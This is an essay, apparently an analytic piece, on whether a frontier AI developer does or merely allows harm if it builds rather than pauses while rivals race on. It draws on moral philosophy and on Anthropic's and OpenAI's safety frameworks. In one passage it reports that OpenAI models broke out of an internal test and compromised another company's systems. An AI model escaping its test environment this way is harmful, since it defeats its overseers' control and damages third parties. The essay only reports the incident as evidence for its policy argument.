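# Doing, allowing and rivals' choices in comparing AI catastrophes

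## The choice between building and pausing

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many people who work there believe that such a system could cause a global catastrophe, even human extinction. They fear that people will lose control of a system whose aims nobody intended, or that someone will use one to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. A developer that shares these fears could pause its work on more powerful systems. But its rivals might carry on, and if they take less care, the pause could leave the world in more danger than before, although no catastrophe that followed would come from the developer's own system.

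The developer therefore has to compare a catastrophe it would cause with one it would leave others to cause. Moral philosophers have long argued over a simpler form of this comparison, asking whether killing is worse than letting die and, if so, why.

People inside the companies describe their position in similar terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon wrote that staff there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly. Two colleagues who stayed confirmed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who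 leads another research team, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic describes "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that a pause by one company alone would change the front-runner but accomplish much less than a pause by all.

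Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which each side does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. That may well fit companies competing for customers. But the moral problem remains even for a developer that seeks no advantage and cares only about the danger to the world.

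### Doing, allowing and the other terms

In general, doing harm means bringing it about through one's own conduct, as when someone holds a swimmer's head under water. Allowing harm means failing to prevent a preventable harm that comes from another source, as when someone watches a swimmer drown with a life preserver within reach. Enabling harm lies somewhere between the two. It means removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm from another source, as when someone pulls away the net beneath a person who has already jumped from a burning building. Philosophers disagree about whether enabling is a kind of allowing or a category of its own.

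The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not depend on intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out. A driver who runs someone over by accident has still killed them, while a person who lets a child drown to inherit the child's money has allowed the death on purpose. The distinction does not depend on certainty either. A poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim if they work. So a developer whose system causes a catastrophe cannot claim to have merely allowed it on the grounds that its intentions were good and the odds were low.

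The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm, other things being equal. The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a case in which this distinction seems to outweigh even a large difference in numbers. A driver is taking five people to hospital for an anti-venom they need before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town, and one healthy person is blocking the only road. The driver can arrive in time only by driving over that person. Most people think the driver must not do it, even though five will die instead of one.

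A constraint is a moral rule against doing something even when doing it would prevent others from doing more of the same thing. Suppose a shop assistant knows that if £20 vanishes from the till tonight, the owner will install a camera that will stop two colleagues from stealing £20 each. An assistant who accepts a constraint against stealing will still not take the money. Philippa Foot, who started much of the modern debate, described a graver case in which a judge can stop a riot that would kill five innocent people only by framing and killing an innocent man. Foot held that the judge must not do so.

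The rioters in Foot's case are intervening agents, meaning people or bodies whose own free choice comes between someone's conduct and the harm. A more ordinary example is a thief who finds a car unlocked, drives it away and hits a cyclist. The owner's carelessness contributed to the harm, but the thief chose to take the car. A rival company plays a similar role if it decides to launch a dangerous system after a more careful developer has paused.

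Rankings of outcomes can be agent-neutral or agent-relative. Derek Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the idea with a phone call that would make a friend happy. Suppose Ann has time for one call, which would please her friend or a stranger equally. If all that matters is that someone is happy, the two outcomes tie in everyone's ranking. A ranking that is the same for everyone is agent-neutral. If it matters that the friend is Ann's, Ann ranks the call to her friend first, while the stranger's friends rank the other call first. These rankings are agent-relative because the order depends on who is ranking the outcomes.

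The same contrast applies to harm. An agent-neutral ranking treats a death that Ann causes as just as bad as an equal death that Ben causes, while an agent-relative ranking may place the death each person causes lower for that person. Some philosophers prefer not to describe morality in terms of aims and rankings, and instead treat a constraint as a limit on how people may pursue whatever aims they have. Foot's judge may refuse to kill on either description.

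### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the developer builds, there is a 5% chance that its own system causes a global catastrophe and a 5% chance that a rival's system does. The two never happen together, so the total chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the developer pauses, its own system causes no catastrophe, but the chance that a rival's system causes one rises to 15%.

| Choice | Catastrophe from the developer's system | Catastrophe from a rival's system | Total |
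|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Pause | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Suppose also that the catastrophes would be equally large and that the two choices don't differ in any other important way, such as in the benefits of AI. A developer who considers only outcomes would then build, because building adds 5 percentage points of risk from its own system but removes 10 points of risk from rivals, reducing the total risk by 5 points.

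Nobody has measured figures like these. They illustrate a belief that some developers hold, which needs explaining because it is not obvious why one company's building should make another company's system safer. Amodei (2026) offers an explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that a careful developer publishes, and they feel pressure to match its practices when they lose recruits to it. Its systems may also help defend against systems that others build carelessly. Amodei concludes that such a company could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it.

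The 5% in the rival's column of the first row matters as much as the 15% below it. In the discussion on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread critical of Anthropic on the web forum LessWrong, one participant imagines an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and at 30% if another company does. Someone objects in reply that the two figures cannot be compared directly, because the other companies will not stop once Anthropic has succeeded. The objection is sound, because a developer that builds adds its own risk to whatever risk its rivals still pose. A comparison that omits the rivals' remaining risk makes the case for building look stronger than it is.

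The example also depends on the figure for rivals after a pause. At 10%, the totals would be equal. Below 10%, pausing would be safer and would also keep the developer from doing harm, so there would be no conflict. The moral problem arises only if a pause would raise the danger from rivals by more than the developer's own system adds.

Real choices have more than two options. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay falls between the two rows of the table. The two-row version is still better for thinking about the choice, because it shows the whole conflict between outcomes and conduct in two lines.

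### Why a developer might still pause

All of the risk in the second row depends on other people's choices. If the developer pauses and a catastrophe follows, a rival will have built and launched the system, perhaps against every warning. Building carries a 5% chance that the developer's own actions will destroy people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing can agree with every number in the table and still think that a 5-point gain in overall safety is too small to justify taking that chance.

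Replying that somebody else would have taken the same risk does not help the developer much. Frances Howard-Snyder describes Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. Had Franz stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz has still plainly killed the prisoner, and his act is no less wrong because Hans would have done it. A participant in the LessWrong thread predicts that most people would likewise not be pacified to hear that other companies were already putting everyone's lives at risk.

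But the developer in the worked example differs from Franz in an important way, because building lowers the total risk by a third and so benefits everyone, whereas the prisoner gains nothing from having Franz as his torturer instead of Hans. This makes the developer more like Foot's judge, who could save four lives on balance. But the judge would kill a particular man for certain to save others, while the developer would expose everybody to a risk, including the people it hopes to protect.

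A serious objection to pausing is that a developer shouldn't care so much about whose system does the damage. Ingmar Persson finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. On this view, a developer that pauses protects its own moral record while the rest of humanity bears the extra 5 points of risk. Warren Quinn's defence of the doctrine offers a reply, because it starts from the victim rather than the purity of the agent. Quinn argues that if others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than the person loses, that person has no real say over his own body. A developer could pause out of respect for that say rather than concern for its own record. Quinn's argument alone does not settle whether this respect justifies 5 points of added danger to the same people.

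### Badness, justification and blame

Arguments about the race often confuse which outcome is worse, which act is harder to justify, and who would be to blame. In the LessWrong thread, someone asks whether being killed by one company's AI is any different from being killed by another's. It makes no difference to the victims, and an agent-neutral ranking treats the two deaths as equally bad. But one company may still need stronger reasons for what it does than the other, just as killing may be harder to justify than letting die even when the deaths are equally bad.

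A pair of cases from James Rachels shows that how hard an act is to justify differs from how blameworthy it is. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn thinks Rachels misunderstands the doctrine, which concerns how much it takes to justify an act. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the doctrine allows that they behaved equally badly.

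Quinn's own example is a break-in. A householder's right to keep out the police is easier to override than the right to keep out ordinary citizens, so the police need less of a reason to enter. But an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by ordinary citizens. Quinn says blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right.

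The table does not include developers' motives. One developer might build after honestly trying to estimate the risks, but be mistaken about what morality permits. It would have acted without justification, yet deserve only mild blame. Another might build for the money, knowing the same figures, and deserve considerable blame even if building happened to be permissible. A third might pause only to avoid lawsuits, indifferent to the 15% that it leaves behind, and we could think badly of it without thinking that it had to build. Marks's remark that companies act from commercial pressure as well as fear of their rivals is therefore relevant to how much blame they deserve, but it does not show whether building is right.

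Blaming the rival does not settle what the developer should do either. In Foot's case, the rioters are to blame for the five deaths, but it still makes sense to ask what the judge should have done to stop them.

### The order of the judgment

The judgment has several steps, and the order matters because an early answer can make later steps unnecessary.

1. Establish what rivals would do after a pause. In the worked example, if their risk would stay below 10%, the developer should pause and the remaining steps fall away.
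2. Classify each catastrophe as done, enabled or allowed. This includes asking whether the developer's presence is a barrier against rivals, which a pause would remove.
3. Decide what changes because a rival chooses freely, and because many developers contribute to the danger.
4. Decide how much more a caused catastrophe counts than one left to others. The answers range from nothing to an absolute prohibition.
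5. Apply the constraint to risks, since the developer would impose a 5% chance of disaster and not a certain one.
6. Ask whether building lowers the risk to each person whom it endangers. Someone who would face a 10% risk instead of 15% may have no complaint against the developer.
7. Rank the outcomes, with whatever extra weight the earlier steps support, and work out the choice.
8. Separate responsibility for harm from partiality, the extra weight that people give to the interests of their own country, company or associates.
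9. Check the verdict against experiments on moral judgment, which can reveal whether it rests on the case itself or on the way someone described it.

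## Establishing what rivals would do after a pause

The 15% in the worked example is a prediction about other companies. Nobody can test it directly, because a developer either builds or pauses and sees only how its rivals behave after the choice it made. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless built predictions of this kind into their safety rules.

### From absolute to marginal risk

The fullest statement is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which reached version 3.4 in July. Anthropic says there that it used to promise to reduce the chance of its own models causing a catastrophe (the absolute risk) to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It now holds that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead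 with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is a forecast, since Anthropic says that the situation "has not yet arisen".

The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. For example, protection against governments that try to steal its most advanced models now appears only among the recommendations.

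Anthropic also describes when it may appeal to marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. It defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the worked example, the developer's absolute risk is 5%, which makes building look dangerous, but its marginal risk is minus 5 percentage points because building lowers the total risk.

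The developer needs to justify the word "unavoidably." The risk from rivals is most plausibly unavoidable in cases of misuse. If a terrorist could get the same help from a rival's model, one more model that offers it adds little danger. But this reasoning can only show that a developer adds little risk. To show that building makes the world safer, as in the worked example, the developer has to claim that its presence changes what rivals do or how dangerous their systems are, which would mean that the risk from rivals was partly avoidable.

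Anthropic has put some checks on its use of the argument. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges that the risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, the report must also cover four further matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing them;
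- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

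An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. In the third, a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

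None of these commitments covers the worked example, where rivals are close behind and less careful. For cases outside the appendix, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

### How the exception became the rule

Anthropic's old promise was more conditional than it appears in its own summary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI, traces the exceptions through successive versions. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, at a time when AI could help with the defence. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent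 safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then also press the US government to act.

Before Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now starts with weaker safeguards for future models and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any protection already in place. But when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards now remain in place, where previously the strict ones would have. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies.

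In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, which weakened its case that others should act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged might also be impossible for one company to achieve, including security against the most capable state attackers, which a RAND report calls "currently not possible".

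These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have met its own standards, but they are weaker evidence that a pause would make the world more dangerous. A company that cannot secure a model can still decline to train it, and the case against declining depends on what its rivals would do next.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a narrower provision. If another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has occurred, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information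 to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when it appeared.

OpenAI can use this provision only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic's reasoning relies on what rivals are likely to do. OpenAI's version is therefore easier to check, but it gives little guidance to a developer deciding whether to build first. The fourth condition also offers less protection than it seems to. If every developer adopted it, one reckless company could weaken safeguards everywhere, because the others could lower their standards to just above that company's.

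The provision appears to be still in force. When OpenAI published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI 2026). In September it applied the framework to its new Astra model, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as the company's first to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a framework still in progress. It is not clear whether the new version will keep the provision on rivals.

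### What Amodei concedes

Amodei's two essays of 2026 complicate the forecast. In September, he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, since the others need partners.

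In November, Amodei admitted to "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company can do more to move others towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also said that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead. These concessions weaken the case for staying ahead, because if the leader speeds everyone up and a company in second place can still improve its rivals' behaviour, a careful developer might reduce the total risk by dropping back a little. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, but nobody has measured either effect.

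He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely.

### The objection that the argument fulfils itself

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, leads other companies to race towards it too. He accepts that Anthropic also encourages them to improve their safety practices. But he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he thinks this benefit doesn't make up for the racing.

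Suppose two careful companies would each prefer that nobody build, but each builds because it expects the other to. Both predictions come true, and each company can then cite the other's building as proof that pausing would have been useless. Something like this may be happening between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors. In December 2026, the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reported that OpenAI, too, argues that a lab holding back on its own can fall behind competitors.

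The objection does not prove the 15% wrong, since a prediction that comes true because people act on it is still true. But it does show that the developer has answered too narrow a question. Rivals might well carry on if one company quietly stopped, yet agree to stop if that company offered a joint pause. The figure for a lone pause does not apply to the second case.

Anthropic's second commitment in the appendix is partly such an offer, but it applies only if all competitors at the highest level can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic is not bound by it if even one cannot or will not. Outside evaluators could help by giving each company better evidence of what the others were doing.

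Some evidence suggests that rivals can slow down. After OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for labs to act together to ensure that safety keeps up with capabilities.

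OpenAI's slowdown counts against the assumption that a rival will press on whatever happens. It is not evidence that OpenAI would follow Anthropic into a pause, since an accident with OpenAI's own models prompted it. The objection is weaker against companies that would race for profit or national advantage even without the careful developer's example.

### What a pause might do

Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that there is a real collective action problem. But their first reaction to the dropped pause commitment was negative, because without it Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments and competitors to act. They think Anthropic would not have the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying going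 ahead. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would increase the danger from rivals that Anthropic gives as its reason for the change.

They warmed to the policy on closer study. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. On balance, they would rather the company be open about what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

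A bolder alternative comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

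Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The two thus agree that China would catch up during a long American pause. Amodei takes this as a reason to keep building, but Lifland takes it as a reason to seek a deal while there is still a lead to bargain with. Which of them is right depends largely on whether China would negotiate and keep its word, and neither a pause nor a refusal to pause has tested that yet.

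### The six-week delay

Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small real case. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), and that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion.

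Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. Both can be right, because six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead even though the company's other research and all of its rivals' work continue during the delay.

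Another of Anthropic's measures may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

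These estimates concern partial slowdowns, so we cannot infer from them how much time a full pause would gain. The delay is also too recent to show how competitors respond. But it does show that a developer can put itself at a considerable competitive disadvantage while gaining the world very little time. A company should know this before it treats a short delay as a test of what pausing can achieve.

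### Four checks on the 15%

A developer can make its forecast easier to examine by breaking it into parts. Suppose that, after a pause, there is a 75% chance that some rival builds a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that such a system, if built, causes one. Multiplying the two gives the 15% in the worked example. Pausing is safer whenever the result is below 10%. The table changes one assumption at a time, again with invented numbers.

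| Check | Assumption | Rivals' risk after a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% chance that a rival builds, 20% danger if it does | 15% |
| Would rivals build at all? | An agreement lowers the chance of building to 40% | 8% |
| How soon? | Two more years of safety research lower the danger to 12% | 9% |
| How dangerously? | The next company in line is reckless, and the danger is 30% | 22.5% |

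**Would rivals build at all?** The gaps of a few months between companies suggest that several could. Whether they would depends on how long the pause lasts and how governments react. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thinks sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Without regulation or an agreement, it is hard to believe that every capable company would hold back for years. But a developer that gives this as a reason to reject a pause should also say what it would do to bring about an agreement.

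If only the leading company pauses, the second company reaches the same capabilities a few months after the leader would have, or perhaps somewhat later if the leader had been speeding everyone up. This delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. A lone pause is therefore unlikely to achieve the improvement in the table's third row unless it persuades others to slow down. Extra time also helps only if people use it for safety research or negotiation.

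How much danger a pause adds depends on which rival takes the lead and how careful it is. If the next company in line is nearly as careful as the one that pauses, the danger may hardly rise, but a reckless successor could make the pause disastrous. Each developer has an interest in thinking itself the most careful, so outsiders should compare the developers' safeguards wherever they can. A rival's care may also change after the pause, because a company with a comfortable lead has less need to cut corners, while one fighting for first place may cut more.

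**Does one's own building change any of these?** This check affects the other row of the original comparison, where building reduces rivals' risk from 15% to 5%. Anthropic can point to some influence. Within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now done so. But adopting a policy doesn't necessarily prevent a catastrophe, and a two-thirds reduction in risk is a lot to expect from setting a good example.

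Suppose, more modestly, that the developer's safety research reduces the danger of a rival's system from 20% to 12%. With a 75% chance that a rival builds, the risk from rivals is 9%, and the developer's own 5% brings the total to 14%, slightly better than the 15% after a pause. Now suppose that the developer's progress also raises the chance that a rival builds from 75% to 90%. The risk from rivals becomes 10.8% and the total 15.8%, so even this modest acceleration of the race is enough to make pausing safer.

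The usual error is to treat rivals' conduct as fixed when considering a pause but as open to influence when describing the benefits of building. If nothing the developer did could affect its rivals, their risk would be 15% in both rows, and building would raise the total to 20%. The argument that building makes the world safer works only if rivals respond to the developer, so a forecast also has to include the responses that make them more dangerous.

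## Deciding whether a catastrophe is done or allowed

Suppose the forecast is right and a pause would raise the risk from rivals to 15%. If the developer builds, its own system may cause a catastrophe, and if it pauses, a rival's system may. The developer seems to do the first and allow the second, though both labels are open to dispute. A developer might say that it only did what a rival would have done in its place, and a critic of pausing might say that the pause itself caused the rival's catastrophe.

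People can make a difference both to harms they do and to harms they allow, so a useful test must distinguish these two ways of making a difference, rather than only ask whether the developer's conduct made one. When houseplants die because their owner forgot to water them, the neglect made the difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also caused the deaths on most widely accepted theories of causation. A pause can make a difference in the same way. In the worked example, 10 of the 15 points of risk from rivals exist only because the developer stopped.

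### Tracing the harm to its source

Philippa Foot asked what part an agent plays in the sequence of events that leads to a harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she wrote that someone can let such a sequence run by forbearing to prevent it, as when they leave a leaking tap alone, or by enabling it, as when they pull out a plug. In the later *Killing and Letting Die*, she counted a person as the agent of a harm if they originated the sequence behind it or sustained it, meaning they kept it going when it would otherwise have stopped. On this account, people do harm by originating or sustaining a harmful sequence, and allow harm by enabling it or forbearing to prevent it.

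Foot applied this to side effects too. She held that we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that will save many, even though nobody wants the poisoning. Similarly, a developer that builds in the hope of making the world safer, and then loses control of its system, never wanted the catastrophe but started the sequence by training and launching the system. If it pauses instead, a rival starts the sequence, and the developer at most chooses not to prevent it or removes an obstacle to it.

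Warren Quinn objected that people can allow harm when no threat exists yet. Suppose a man always lights his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man allowed this death, but the neighbour did not seem to be in danger beforehand. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, replies that what matters is whether the agent's behaviour is part of the fatal sequence, not the order of events. In the furnace case, the sequence consists of the worsening weather and the neighbour's frailty. A developer that pauses can therefore allow a catastrophe even if a rival begins work on the dangerous system only afterwards.

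Woollard also shows why sustaining has to count as doing. A heavy rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, with a person stuck in one branch. Jones reaches through a hole and pushes the rock into that branch. He did not start the rock rolling, but he has killed the person. A developer could resemble Jones if it sold a rival the technology that went into a disastrous system and then paused. But the sale, not the pause, would make the developer part of the sequence.

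Quinn's test depends on the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, the agent does harm, and if it is a failure to act, the agent allows it. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates this with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital and passes a third man, Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. Driving on is an action, but it contributes to Charlie's death only by explaining why the rescuer didn't free him. If the rescuer had pushed the boulder towards Charlie to clear the road, the push would have been the most direct contribution.

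A company that pauses development usually still takes other actions, such as moving researchers to other work or lobbying for regulation. But these actions contribute to a rival's catastrophe only by leaving the company without an advanced system that could have influenced the rival's system or defended against it. If the company instead builds a system that causes the catastrophe, launching that system contributes far more directly.

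Quinn added that an object's action can count as the agent's own. Suppose someone on a train sees a person tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it run on because it is taking them where they want to go. Quinn held that this passenger kills the person. By the same reasoning, a developer that notices its system behaving dangerously, and leaves it running because it wants the results, does harm even though it takes no action. Rivals' actions do not count as the developer's own in this way, at least if the developer would be glad to see someone stop them.

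The weak point in Quinn's account is that he doesn't explain what separates an action from an inaction. Jonathan Bennett asked, in effect, why pushing the boulder should count as an action when we could describe it as not leaving the boulder where it was.

*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015) sets out and criticises a more precise test from Woollard's later book. On this test, an agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from their behaviour to the harm. A fact is "substantial" if it involves a change or addition to the world. Positive facts, about what is the case, are substantial, while negative facts, about what is not the case, are substantial only if they go against our normal expectations.

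Suppose a car with someone inside is on a slope above a cliff. If a bystander pushes the car, the push, the rolling and the fall are all substantial links. If the car is already rolling and the bystander doesn't put a rock in its way, the link between the bystander and the fall is the absence of a rock, and the bystander allows the death. In the worked example, the developer trained and launched the system that did the damage. If the developer pauses instead, it is connected to a rival's catastrophe only through the absence of its own system and any influence that would have come with it.

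Blair's objections show that expectations are an unreliable basis for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. Woollard relies on them to explain why someone who uses a device to suck all the oxygen out of a victim's house has done harm, although the victim dies from the absence of something. But in a war where bombs that consume oxygen are common, airless rooms would surprise nobody, so on Woollard's account someone who set off such a bomb would apparently only have allowed the deaths. Blair is right to reject that conclusion. An AI system could likewise kill people by cutting off their electricity, and its developer would have done that harm even if people had become used to blackouts.

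### Imagining the agent away

A second family of tests depends on what would have happened without the agent. Shelly Kagan, who examined these tests in order to attack the distinction between doing and allowing, began with the simplest, which is whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the agent had never existed. This test works well for the two swimmers, because without the agent the one held under water would have lived and the one left to drown would still have died.

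But Kagan also described a king whose youngest son squanders his inheritance and later begs his elder brother, who is now king, for food. The elder refuses, and the younger starves. If the elder had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the elder killed him, though he obviously only let him die. The test could give the same wrong result for a developer that pauses. If the developer's early successes drew other companies into the race, their systems might never have existed without it. By the test, the developer would then have done the harm in any catastrophe that a rival causes after the pause. The developer's earlier conduct may deserve criticism, but that doesn't make the pause a way of doing harm.

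Alan Donagan proposed imagining that the agent exists but doesn't act, perhaps because they are asleep. We could narrow the test further and imagine only that the agent had not behaved in this particular way. Kagan noted that the distinction between doing and allowing then disappears. If someone refuses to save Maude and watches her drown, the refusal counts as a killing because she would have lived without it, and every other failure to help likewise counts as doing harm. People who call a rival's catastrophe the developer's doing, simply because it would not have happened without the pause, are using this last version of the test.

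Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, classified an agent's contribution to a harm by how many of the agent's possible movements would have led to it. The contribution is positive if only a few would have, and negative if nearly all would have. Suppose a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff and John could stop it by putting a rock in its path. If he doesn't, his contribution is negative, because almost anything else he might do would let the vehicle go over. If he kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, his contribution is positive, because few movements would have dislodged the rock.

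We cannot count the movements, since there are infinitely many on each side, so Bennett compared how specific they are. For each movement that would dislodge the rock, there is an equally specific near miss, such as a kick with the same foot in a slightly different direction. The near misses alone take up as much of John's range of possible movement as the successful kicks do, and the range also includes all the movements that are nothing like a kick. The successful kicks must therefore take up only a tiny part of it.

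Training and launching an advanced AI system also requires a great many people to move in very particular ways, and most of what a company's staff could do with their time would not produce one. So if we set rivals aside, a catastrophe from the developer's own system counts as positive on Bennett's measure. A rival's catastrophe after a pause counts as negative, because most of what the staff might do would leave the rival unchecked. But the measure applies to one body at one moment, and Bennett gave no way to measure a company's options over several years.

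*Positive and Negative Relevance* (Bennett 1983) distinguishes what happens because someone did something from what happens because they did not do something. Bennett intended this distinction to replace the ordinary one between doing and allowing, which he thought vague and already full of moral judgments. He also thought his own distinction had no moral importance in itself.

### When a replacement is waiting

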